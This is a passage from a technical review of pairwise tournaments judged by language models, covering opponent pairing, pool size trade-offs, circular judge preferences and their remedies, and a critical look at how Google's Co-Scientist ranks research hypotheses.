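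Each match requires reading two solutions, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal compute. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, scoring each of the same 16 solutions three times and averaging the results. That might not have helped much, since scores often reached the maximum. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions scored 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow to pass.

Matches also did better than single scores on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each issue. The chosen fix worked for 33.3 percent of issues with matches, 28.3 percent with single scores and 26.3 percent when the program took the first fix. In the paper's printed examples, single scores rank the fixes almost in the order they were numbered, which suggests that many of the scores tied.

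The paper includes one case where matches did worse. The judge passed over a short fix that solved the problem and chose a complicated one that introduced new errors. The researchers point out that a more complex fix can look more thorough next to a simple one.

Choosing opponents carefully helped less than these results might suggest. On 131 programming problems, with 48 matches each, V1 reached 76.3 percent accuracy and random pairing reached 72.5 percent. The difference is five problems, which could be chance. Random opponents are therefore a reasonable default, especially when waiting time matters.

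Singh and colleagues also used V1 as a fitness signal in Recursive Self-Aggregation, a search in which a model repeatedly merges groups of four solutions into new ones. After every second step, V1 ranked the 16 current solutions and the search kept the top eight. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the search with V1 reached 93.3 percent accuracy in less time than the original search needed for a similar result. Selecting by single scores made the search slower than using no selection.

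### Pairing in AutoSG

*AutoSG* uses a similar two-phase rule to rank 11 programs. Until each has played three matches, the pairs that have played the fewest go first. After that, the program picks the pair with the highest priority until each candidate has played six:

priority = 1000 / (|*R*₁ − *R*₂| + 1) + 10 × (6 − *m*)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the candidates' Elo ratings, and *m* is the average number of matches they have played. The first term is 1000 for equal ratings but only about 20 for a gap of 50 points. The second term is 30 when both candidates have played three matches. Pairs with almost identical ratings therefore always go first. At a gap of 50 points, closeness in rating counts for about as much as two missing matches.

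Another rule skips any match between candidates whose ratings are more than 400 points apart and whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. With the published settings, this rule should almost never apply. Each rating's deviation starts at 350 points and is still about 257 after six matches. At that point, the intervals separate only when the ratings are more than 1,000 points apart, and even an undefeated candidate and one that has lost every match would normally be closer than that.

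The saving comes from the target of six matches per candidate. *AutoSG* used 35 of the 55 possible pairs, or 63.64 percent. In nine runs, it also tested the candidates on real problems, and it reports that the tournament reliably identified a top performer. It reports no comparison with random pairing, so the result is not evidence for this priority formula.

### More candidates or more matches

With a fixed budget, a search can write more candidates or judge fewer of them more carefully. Chen and colleagues' round-by-round formula shows the trade-off for a knockout. The table assumes that one candidate in five is good and that writing a candidate costs as much as one judge call. Each row uses between 121 and 127 calls, and the last three columns give the chance that the winner is good:

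| Candidates | Judge calls per match | Judge right 80% of the time | Same, but errors repeat | Judge right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 92% | 92% | 44% |
| 32 | 3 | 96% | 84% | 51% |
| 16 | 7 | 95% | 71% | 55% |
| 8 | 17 | 83% | 57% | 57% |

If the judge is accurate and its errors are independent, a fairly large pool with a few calls per match works best. A weak judge needs a smaller pool, because each extra round gives a good candidate another chance to lose. If the judge repeats its errors, extra calls on the same pair don't help, and it is better to generate more candidates.

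Adding candidates also carries a risk that the table leaves out. The formula assumes that the judge is right more often than wrong on every pair, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that the judge prefers for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that used an imperfect checker to choose the best of many solutions, in which adding solutions eventually made the results worse.

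The best pool size also depends on how much compute it takes to write a candidate compared with judging a pair. If writing a candidate took as much compute as ten judge calls, the row with 64 candidates would use the equivalent of 703 calls and the row with 16 only 265, for a slightly better result with the accurate judge. That favours smaller pools when each candidate requires a long literature search, and larger ones when each is a short prompt.

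A search that keeps several survivors needs a reliable ranking around the cut-off, which a knockout doesn't provide. With a budget of 100 matches, 40 candidates can each face five opponents, giving a standard error of about 155 Elo points, or 20 candidates can each face ten, giving about 110 points. To choose between these options, the search can split one generation's matches into two random halves, fit ratings to each half, and check whether both select the same survivors. If they mostly agree, the search can use more candidates, and if they don't, it should generate fewer and give each one more opponents.

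## What to do when preferences run in a circle

More matches usually make a ranking more reliable, but they can't settle the order when the judge's preferences are circular (intransitive). If the judge prefers hypothesis A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever one the search ranks first has lost to one of the others.

### Where circles come from

Random error produces some circles. If three candidates are equally good and the judge in effect tosses a coin, their three matches have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them (25 percent) are circular. The rate falls as the candidates differ more in strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is 22 percent if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, and 2 percent if both figures are 90 percent.

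Position bias can produce the same circle every time if the judge always picks the first candidate and the program shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results turns the circle into three ties.

Trade-offs between criteria produce circles that survive both repetition and swapping. Here are three hypotheses with points for their place on each criterion, where 3 is best:

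| Hypothesis | Novelty | Evidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge that prefers whichever hypothesis is better on more criteria can pick A over B for novelty and evidence, B over C for novelty and feasibility, and C over A for evidence and feasibility. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *ELSPR* with rigour, vividness and richness. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. Adding judges can create a circle too. If three judges each used a different one of these criteria, each would be consistent, but their majority preferences would form the same circle.

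A single judge can behave like such a panel if it weighs the criteria differently from one call to the next. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, model a judge's repeated verdicts as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. They also found that patchy knowledge can produce several orderings. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, the main ordering in the fitted mixture put Denver 41st out of 50, while two others put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. A judge of drug hypotheses could similarly misplace a particular protein in some comparisons but not others.

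### What a single rating leaves out

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three matches to one. Every candidate has four wins and four losses, so the Bradley-Terry model rates all three equally and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, even though one candidate in each pair wins three times in four.

Now suppose A and B play eight matches instead of four, and A wins six. Nothing about the judge's preferences has changed, but A now has seven wins in twelve matches, B has five in twelve, and C still has four in eight. C stays at zero by symmetry, so if A's strength is *a*, B's is −*a*, and A's expected wins must add up to seven:

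8 / (1 + e^−2*a*) + 4 / (1 + e^−*a*) = 7

The solution is *a* = 0.202, which puts A about 70 Elo points above B, with C halfway between them. That ranking comes entirely from the schedule, and doubling the matches between B and C would have put B on top instead.

Missing matches do more damage. If A and C never meet, the only data are that A beats B and B beats C, so the model rates A 382 points above C, even though C would beat A three times in four. Sparse schedules leave most pairs unplayed, so a search that uses one can't detect this kind of error from the ratings alone.

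Ratings also depend on the mix of candidates in the pool. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that copies of an opponent inflate the Elo rating of whoever beats it. If the pool contains two copies of B and every pair plays four matches, A rises to +44 points, both copies of B stay at zero and C falls to −44. Searches routinely produce near-copies because they make new candidates by rewriting old ones.

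### How often judges' preferences are circular

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from 20 language models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave. They treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. The table shows the share of instructions on which the verdicts on three models' answers were intransitive:

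| Judge | Near-even results | Three models far apart | Three models close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Counted as ties | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Counted as wins | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Counted as ties | 21.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Counted as wins | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The paper concludes that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more intransitive, but this depends heavily on how it treats ties. It counts a violation when A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, although this pattern isn't a circle. A sensible judge would produce it whenever two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo does about as well as GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, were deciding GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. Such a bias can make a judge consistent, since ranking everything by length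 never produces a circle.

The order of the answers played a large part. For the three closely matched models, 67 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 violations came on instructions where swapping the order had changed at least one verdict. Position bias may not have caused them all, since verdicts also change with order when the answers are nearly equal. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations rose slightly, probably because averaging its conflicting verdicts created more ties.

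Changing the prompt did little good. A checklist of yes-or-no questions reduced violations from 68 to 64. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised violations to 153.

Intransitivity also affected the ranking of the models. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, only a fifth of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. A round robin with Bradley-Terry ratings agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.854, compared with 0.814 for the fixed opponent. Since the Bradley-Terry step can't change the order in a full round robin, the gain must come from the wider range of opponents, and perhaps from the many additional comparisons. Correcting for answer length helped far more, raising the correlation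 to 0.950 for the fixed opponent and 0.964 for the round robin.

Their alternative to the round robin, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), adds a new model to an existing ranking much as a binary search would. It picks opponents near the model's current estimated place and refits the ratings as results arrive. Placing a model among 20 takes about five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with the human votes almost as well as those from the round robin. However, each comparison averages verdicts over the whole set of instructions. In a search, each comparison may be a single verdict, so one early mistake or circular preference could send the new model to the wrong part of the ranking.

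Averaging over instructions also explains why Xu and colleagues found no circles between whole models in their main experiment. A search that ranks hypotheses for one task has no such average, so the relevant rates are those for single instructions.

Yu and colleagues report a far higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 68 percent, but they measured something else. For each question, they drew an arrow between every two answers pointing to the better one, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order in which the answers were shown. The 68 percent is the share of answers that belong to a group of three or more in which every answer can be reached from every other by following arrows, excluding groups made up entirely of ties. Because two-way arrows count, one clear win and two order-dependent verdicts are enough to form a group of three, so the figure mixes position bias and near-ties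 with real circles.

Yu and colleagues used the method to clean training data for judges. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and removed the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, about a fifth of the data. A small judge trained on the rest was more consistent, with 50.5 percent of answers in circular groups, compared with 64.3 percent for one trained on all the data. Its agreement with human preferences was only slightly higher, at 67.1 percent compared with 66.5 percent.

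Measurements from 2026 mostly fall between these extremes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges considered only coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples were circular. These were concentrated in a few documents, and most documents had none. For one document, 30 percent of Mistral Small's triples were circular, close to the maximum possible for eight candidates. A particular search may therefore have many circular preferences even if the average across searches is low.

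Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such results. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 cities, 50 isotopes and 50 people in a moral dilemma, where the model chose which of two people to sacrifice. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. In nearly every case, no single ranking with independent noise could account for the verdicts, even with the wording and order held fixed. However, their test is stricter than a check for circles. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A beats C at least 70 percent of the time, so a result of 60 percent would fail the test without forming a circle.

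The mixture of orderings also predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did, mainly for the moral choices and the isotopes. For jokes, which are closest to the texts in an open-ended search, the improvement was small or absent. A single ranking may therefore work tolerably well for a search even if, in theory, it describes the judge poorly.

### How to tell a real circle from noise

If every pair has met once and there were no ties, the number of circular triples follows from the win totals alone. In a triple without a circle, exactly one candidate beats both of the others. A candidate with *s* wins therefore accounts for *s*(*s* − 1)/2 such triples, and whatever remains is circular:

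circular triples = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2

If six candidates have 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, summing w(w − 1)/2 over their win counts w gives 17, so three of the 20 triples are circular. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing the number of circular triples by its maximum and subtracting the result from one, which gives a coefficient of consistency. In a pool of twelve, like HypoEvolve's, at most 70 of the 220 triples can be circular. A judge choosing at random would produce 55 on average and score 0.21, so a score of zero is worse than chance.

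When the schedule is incomplete, the program can count circles only among triples in which all three candidates have met each other. If it chose the pairs at random, the rate among those triples is an unbiased estimate for the whole pool. A sparse schedule produces few such triples, only about five of the 1,140 when each of 20 candidates meets four random opponents. A Swiss schedule biases the estimate because it pairs candidates of similar strength, where circles are most common.

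Pokharel and colleagues also report that the rate of circles stayed about constant as they looked at larger groups of homeless people and emergency patients, whereas their Bradley-Terry simulation predicted a steep fall. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because they formed the smaller groups by drawing cases at random from the full set. A random triple from such a group is also a random triple from the full set, so the expected rate could not change with group size. Their simulation instead widened the range of quality as it added candidates. Because random sampling preserves the expected rate, a complete round robin among 30 randomly chosen candidates can estimate the rate for several hundred.

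A noisy judge that can recognise clear differences will make fewer circles than the coin-toss rate of 25 percent, so the fitted ratings give a better baseline. The program simulates the same schedule many times with the Bradley-Terry win probabilities, counts the circles each time, and checks whether the real count is unusually high. The fit should include the judge's position bias and a reasonable penalty. Otherwise the rating gaps may be too wide, in which case the simulation will produce too few circles and the check will raise a false alarm.

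Replaying the matches can show whether a circle is real. If the judge is guessing, three new matches reproduce the same circle one time in eight, however many calls decide each match. If each favourite really wins three times in four, and the majority of five calls decides each match, the same circle reappears 72 percent of the time. This takes 15 calls, so it is worth doing only for circles among the leading candidates. The search should vary the order of presentation as it repeats the matches, so that position bias isn't mistaken for a real preference.

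A finer method splits the results into a perfectly transitive component, which ratings can explain, and a perfectly cyclic one, which they can't. *The Network HHD* (2020) shows that any set of pairwise results can be split this way. The program converts each win rate into log-odds, which are positive for the favourite and negative for the underdog. A candidate's rating is the average of its log-odds against every candidate, including zero against itself. The difference between two candidates' ratings is the transitive part of their log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

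In the circle of 3 to 1 results, A has log-odds of +1.10 against B and −1.10 against C, so its rating is zero. The other ratings are also zero, and the results are entirely cyclic. If A instead beats C by 3 to 1, the ratings of A, B and C become 0.73, 0 and −0.73. These predict log-odds of 1.46 for A against C, but the actual value is 1.10, and the other two results are stronger than predicted. Measured by squared log-odds, the ranking accounts for eight-ninths of the results and the cyclic part for one-ninth, even though these preferences contain no circle. A small cyclic share may therefore mean only that the gaps between candidates don't add up.

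This method needs an estimate of each win rate, and a single verdict would give infinite log-odds. Adding half a win to each side avoids that, and using the judge's own probabilities is another option. Some random error also ends up in the cyclic share, so this method needs the same simulated baseline.

### Ratings that can represent a circle

Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo so that it can predict circular results. Their multidimensional Elo gives each candidate a rating *r* and, in its simplest form, two further numbers, *u* and *v*:

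log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ)

The extra term changes sign when the candidates swap roles, as it must. Each candidate's *u* and *v* are its coordinates on a plane. Three candidates with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.13, reproduce the 3 to 1 results exactly.

A test on eight Go programs compared ordinary Elo with multidimensional Elo. Three of the programs formed a cycle, in which one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70 percent of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60 percent of the time. Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Multidimensional Elo got all three right, with probabilities of 72, 98 and 55 percent. A closer fit was to be expected, because multidimensional Elo uses two more numbers per program.

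A search gains less from this than a Go tournament does. Four matches per candidate are too few to estimate three numbers, and the extra numbers are useful for predicting individual matches but not for choosing which candidate to keep. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) also objects to requiring the transitive part to be an Elo rating, and separates the transitive and cyclic parts without that requirement. In the example above, one-ninth of a perfectly transitive set of results came out as cyclic, which shows why the requirement could matter.

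Nash averaging, from the same paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, does assign a value to each candidate. It uses a game in which two players each choose a candidate, or a random mixture of candidates, and score the log-odds that their choice wins. The method finds a mixture that no candidate beats on average, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. Each candidate's value is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the 3 to 1 circle, the mixture contains one-third of each candidate, and all three have a value of zero. If the pool has two copies of B, the copies split B's third and the values stay the same, whereas ordinary Elo moved A and C 88 points apart.

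Nash averaging is sensitive to noise when each pair has met only once. Suppose the judge should rank four candidates A, B, C, D but gets one match wrong, so that D beats A. A still beats B, and B still beats D, so these three form a circle. Nash averaging gives each of them a weight of one third and gives C zero. D now ties for first place, above C, even though it lost to both B and C. The method suits small groups of finalists that have played many matches better than a whole pool in the middle of a search.

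### How a search can go round in circles

Suppose a search starts with A as its champion and replaces the champion whenever a new candidate beats it. A candidate like C beats A, one like B beats C, and then one like A beats B, which returns the search to where it started. If each champion is rated only against the one it replaced, every 3 to 1 result adds 191 Elo points. After these three replacements, the champion's rating has risen by 573 points, although it is no better than the first champion.

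A larger pool doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the pool with two copies of B, C had the lowest rating, so a search that keeps three of the four would discard it, even though only C could beat A. A-like candidates then take over until a rewrite produces something like C again, which beats them all and restarts the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues mention, however, that ecologists have linked intransitivity to biodiversity. If no type dominates, several can persist, provided the pool is large enough not to lose one by accident.

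Most of the evidence that this is a practical problem comes from game-playing programs. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that self-play, in which a program trains against itself, struggles when the transitive part of a game is too weak. Xu and colleagues cite the systems that learned StarCraft and Dota 2, which trained against populations of opponents instead of a single one. Judges' verdicts on texts seem much less circular than some games, so a search over hypotheses is more likely to move among nearly equal top candidates than to cycle endlessly between clearly different kinds, though it would report progress in either case.

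### Which remedies help

The most direct way to deal with this false progress is to keep an archive of former champions, unchanged, and have each new champion play a sample of them. After one lap of the circle, the archive holds A, B and C. A new candidate equivalent to A wins 50, 75 and 25 percent of its matches against them. It averages 50 percent, so it has not improved on the archive as a whole. A candidate that is really better should beat all three. The archive requires a few extra matches per champion, and its members should represent different strengths, since ten versions of B would inflate the score of anything that beats B.

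Judging each criterion separately removes the circles that come from trade-offs. The judge compares hypotheses on novelty, evidence and feasibility in separate calls, which triples the number of calls, and each criterion gets its own ratings. The search must then combine these ratings using fixed weights, because counting the criteria each candidate wins brings the circle back. In the table of three hypotheses, equal weights give a three-way tie. If evidence counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, C comes first with 2.25 points, followed by A with 2 and B with 1.75. The researcher has to choose the weights, but the choice is at least visible. Some noise will remain, as the circles in Gupta and Kumar's single-criterion test suggest.

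Keeping several winners avoids choosing weights too early. If A, B and C beat every other candidate but form a circle among themselves, all three can survive, and a later rewrite may combine the novelty of one with the evidence of another. At the end of the search, a researcher can compare their trade-offs and choose among them. However, noise enlarges these groups. One wrong verdict can connect a weak candidate to the leaders, as it did with D, so the search should confirm a circle with repeated matches before reserving places for its members.

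There is little reason to repair the verdicts. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every circle, then compared the resulting rankings with human ones. Agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. When circles are rare and look like noise, an ordinary win rate or Bradley-Terry fit over a balanced schedule works as well as repairing the verdicts.

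Pointwise scores can't form circles as long as each candidate keeps one score, because numbers have an order. Circles can return if the judge rescores the candidates for every comparison. With stored scores, the ranking doesn't depend on the schedule or on which other candidates are in the pool, and moving from A to C to B and back to A can't count as progress. But the judge has to combine novelty, evidence and feasibility into a single number, using weights that nobody sees and that may change between calls. Scores of 8 for A and 7 for C also hide that C is better on two of the three criteria, which the researcher might have wanted to know before discarding it. Separate scores for each criterion keep that information and still avoid circles, if the researcher is willing to set the weights.

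## How Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several programs, all running on the Gemini language model, propose, criticise and rewrite research hypotheses. It uses Elo ratings from judged matches between hypotheses to choose which ones to develop further. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and its first tests. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on the system on 19 May 2026, together with a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

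### From a research goal to a first rating

A researcher starts by describing a goal in ordinary language. In one example from the preprint, the goal is to explain what contributes to the progression of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The system turns the goal into criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, for judging hypotheses in later reviews and matches. A program called the Generation agent then searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its ALS hypotheses was that stress alters proteins in the nuclear pores, the channels between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. The altered proteins would then trap another protein, TDP-43, and disrupt transport through the pores.

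A hypothesis has to pass a review before it can compete. The Reflection agent first reads it without consulting any sources and discards it if it is clearly flawed or already known. If it passes, the agent searches the literature for a fuller review. It may also break the hypothesis into separate assumptions and check each one, or work through the proposed mechanism step by step to see where it could fail. The agent also looks for published results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories do, but it often finds nothing important, as happened with the ALS hypothesis.

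Each new hypothesis, including a rewrite of a leading one, enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. A rewrite can therefore reach a high rating only through its own matches. The matches may not be the system's main use of computation, because Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says most of it goes to verifying hypotheses, for example by checking their claims against literature and data.

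### Which hypotheses meet

The pool of hypotheses keeps growing, so comparing every pair would soon become impractical. Co-Scientist therefore prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches that involve new or top-ranked ones. The Proximity agent maps how closely the hypotheses are related, which helps the system find similar ones to match and remove duplicates.

Co-Scientist pairs hypotheses mainly by similarity of content, whereas Swiss pairing matches competitors with similar results. Two hypotheses about nuclear pores, for example, share most of their background, so the judge can concentrate on their differences. But if their quality differs greatly, the result provides little information about either one's strength.

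The rule also makes comparisons between different families of ideas less reliable. If hypotheses about nuclear pores were never matched against those about inflammation, each family would keep an average rating of 1200 even if one was far better. Some matches do cross between families, since similarity only makes a match more likely. Giving priority to top-ranked hypotheses probably helps too, because it matches the best-rated hypotheses from different families more often.

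New hypotheses benefit from early matches because Elo ratings settle slowly. Older hypotheses in the middle of the ranking get fewer matches as a result. If one of them lost its first matches because of bad verdicts, it may rarely be matched again, and its rating will then stay too low.

### Debates for the leaders, single verdicts for the rest

When top-ranked hypotheses meet, the judge simulates a debate among a panel of experts, who summarise the two hypotheses and their reviews, ask questions and look for weaknesses. The debate usually lasts three to five turns, with a maximum of ten. For lower-ranked hypotheses, the judge gives a short explanation and a verdict in a single turn. The system therefore uses more compute on the matches that decide which hypotheses lead. In both prompts, the verdict comes after the reasoning, and a tie is not an option.

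Gottweis and colleagues say that debates reduce position bias, but their evaluation does not test this. One hypothesis still comes first in the prompt. A single model also plays every expert, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Since debate has had mixed results elsewhere, a useful test would compare it with two single-turn verdicts, one for each order of the hypotheses.

The judge also receives the reviews, some of which contain numerical scores. The prompt for single-turn matches instructs it to disregard these scores because they "may not be directly comparable across reviews", a common weakness of pointwise scores. The published debate prompt includes the reviews without this instruction. Removing the scores from the reviews would be safer, since a model may not follow an instruction to ignore them.

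### How results shape later hypotheses

The Evolution agent builds new hypotheses from top-ranked ones. It can combine several, simplify one, fill gaps using the literature, or move away from existing ideas altogether. It always adds a new hypothesis and leaves the originals unchanged. For example, it might simplify the ALS hypothesis to involve only one of the pore proteins. If that made the explanation less plausible, the new version should lose its matches, but the original would remain available.

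HypoEvolve keeps six hypotheses per generation, but Co-Scientist doesn't need to remove any after they enter the tournament. It selects by matching highly rated hypotheses more often, using them as material for rewrites and including them in the final research overview. Former leaders stay in the pool, much like the archive that protects a search against cycling. This protection works only if new hypotheses are compared with them, and former leaders get fewer matches once they fall in the ranking.

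The tournament also influences how the system writes. The Meta-review agent summarizes recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a proposed ALS drug that may not pass from the blood into the brain. If 90 percent of reviews mention the problem, the summary should ensure that every later review includes a check for it. The Generation agent can use the same summary to avoid the problem in new hypotheses. *OpenDeepThink* gives its writing model the reasons for individual verdicts, whereas Co-Scientist passes on patterns from many reviews and matches.

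This feedback can spread a bias as easily as a useful criticism. If the judge overrates detailed mechanisms, the system will choose detailed hypotheses to develop, and if lack of detail is a recurring criticism in the debates, the summary will lead to even more detailed hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which proposes a different method of automated discovery, describes Co-Scientist as optimising against an internal fitness from a language-model judge, with laboratory validation outside the system.

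The judge's standards may also change during a search. Gottweis and colleagues say the summary applies to all agents. If this includes the Ranking agent, which runs the matches, that agent follows different instructions in early and late matches, and a rating can combine results from both.

### Do higher ratings go with correct answers?

Nobody knows whether most new research hypotheses are true, so Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult set of multiple-choice science questions. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, let it produce and rate several answers, and checked each answer against the known solution. They then grouped the answers from all the questions into 50-point rating bands, such as 1001 to 1050, and calculated the accuracy of each band. Accuracy generally rose with the rating. The top-rated answer to each question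 was correct 78.4 percent of the time.

This pattern could arise partly because easy questions supply more of the high-rated answers. To check, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times without the rest of the system. For each rating band, they could then compare Co-Scientist's accuracy with Gemini's average accuracy on the same mix of questions.

This is the most direct evidence in the preprint that the ratings measure something other than the judge's preferences. However, accuracy by rating band pools different questions, and Landesberg's results showed that agreement can be good across prompts but much weaker within them.

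The 78.4 percent does concern choices within a question, but it needs a baseline to show how much the tournament helped. If a random pick from Co-Scientist's answers were correct 75 percent of the time, the tournament would have added little, but at 60 percent it would have added a lot. Gottweis and colleagues don't report how often a random pick was correct, or how often the most common answer was. The most common answer would be a useful baseline because finding it requires no matches.

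Even a clear advantage on GPQA might not carry over to new hypotheses. Each GPQA question has one correct answer that experts already know, and the judge may know it or be able to work it out. But a hypothesis about the cause of ALS may depend on facts that nobody has established.

### Ratings that rise during a search

Gottweis and colleagues also looked at 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine, entered into the system by early February 2025. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups, from earliest to latest, and recorded the highest rating and the average of the ten highest ratings in each group. Both measures rose over time when averaged across all the goals.

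This shows that the judge tends to pick the later hypotheses, so the search is improving by its own standard. It doesn't show that those hypotheses are more likely to be true, or that a scientist would prefer them. The system wrote them after receiving feedback from earlier reviews and debates, so they may just suit the judge better. Ratings can also drift for reasons unrelated to quality. Gottweis and colleagues repeatedly warn that the system itself produces the Elo ratings, without independent evidence of which hypotheses are better.

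A smaller test compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with ideas from experts and other language models. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and their best guess at a solution to each. These guesses entered the tournament alongside answers from five language models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. As Co-Scientist used more computation, its hypotheses overtook both in Elo rating. Two of the newer models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computation.

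The comparison favours Co-Scientist in at least three ways:

- **The judge.** Gemini wrote Co-Scientist's hypotheses and also judged the matches, so any preference for its own style would count against the experts and the models from other companies.
- **The criteria.** The debate prompt asks whether a hypothesis is detailed and specific enough. An expert's guess could lose on this point even if the idea behind it is better.
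- **The number of attempts.** Co-Scientist's result is the highest rating, or the average of the ten highest, among many hypotheses. If the system used *K* = 32, random fluctuation alone would put the highest of ten equally good hypotheses about 80 points too high on average. A source that entered only one hypothesis would get no such advantage.

In a related test, Co-Scientist tried to improve the experts' guesses. The ratings of the improved versions first rose about as fast as those of its own hypotheses, then overtook them. Combining an expert's idea with the system's rewriting may therefore work well, but this result depends on the same judge, and Gottweis and colleagues call it preliminary.

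### What the experts preferred

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had written them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, and the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected for each of the four systems under random ranking. Over 11 goals, its ranks total 26, compared with an expected 27.5. If there were no ties, the other three systems averaged 2.55 between them. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, the best-ranked system would typically have averaged about 2.1, so this test gives no real evidence that they preferred Co-Scientist.

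The expert study also provides little support for the Elo ratings. Gottweis and colleagues note that the experts' preferences seem to agree with the systems' relative ratings, but the average ranks are so close that they could easily have come out in a different order. They say the study is too small for reliable conclusions.

The results were more favourable when the researchers had four language models rank the same systems' outputs. Three of the models, including two from OpenAI, preferred Co-Scientist. The preference is therefore not limited to Gemini, although different models may share a bias towards detailed or confident writing.

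None of these comparisons tests the tournament separately from the rest of the system. Co-Scientist also searches the literature, reviews hypotheses several times and rewrites them, and any of these steps could explain an improvement. Experts could test the ratings by comparing high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the same search without seeing the ratings. Researchers could measure the tournament's contribution by running the same system with randomly chosen parents. Gottweis and colleagues leave the study of how the components work together to future work, although Liu and colleagues tested a co-scientist scaffold in their work on HypoEvolve.

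### What the laboratory results add

The preprint includes laboratory findings on three medical problems, with two separate experiments on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer:

| Problem | How the researchers chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | Oncologists chose 5 from 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 of 5 reduced the survival of cancer cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | Experts took the 3 highest-ranked drugs with no earlier data on this cancer | 1 of 3 reduced the survival of cancer cells |
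| Liver fibrosis | Experts chose 3 from 15 top-ranked hypotheses | Drugs for 2 of 3 targets reduced scarring activity in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Spread of antibiotic resistance | Researchers compared the output with their own unpublished finding | The top-ranked hypothesis matched the finding |

These results show that Co-Scientist can suggest ideas worth testing. They are much weaker evidence that the ratings work, because the researchers didn't test low-ranked hypotheses for comparison. If three of five drugs from the bottom of the list had also worked, the ranking would have been useless even though the system's suggestions were good. The experts' judgment also influenced the results in the first and third rows.

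For the drugs with earlier evidence, the researchers chose the shortlist using two pointwise scores instead of Elo. One was Co-Scientist's review score, from 1 to 5, and the other was a score from the DepMap laboratory screens, from 0 to 1. A drug had to score at least 4 on the first and at least 0.99 on the second. The researchers used DepMap mainly to remove obviously wrong candidates and did not expect it to predict whether a drug would work.

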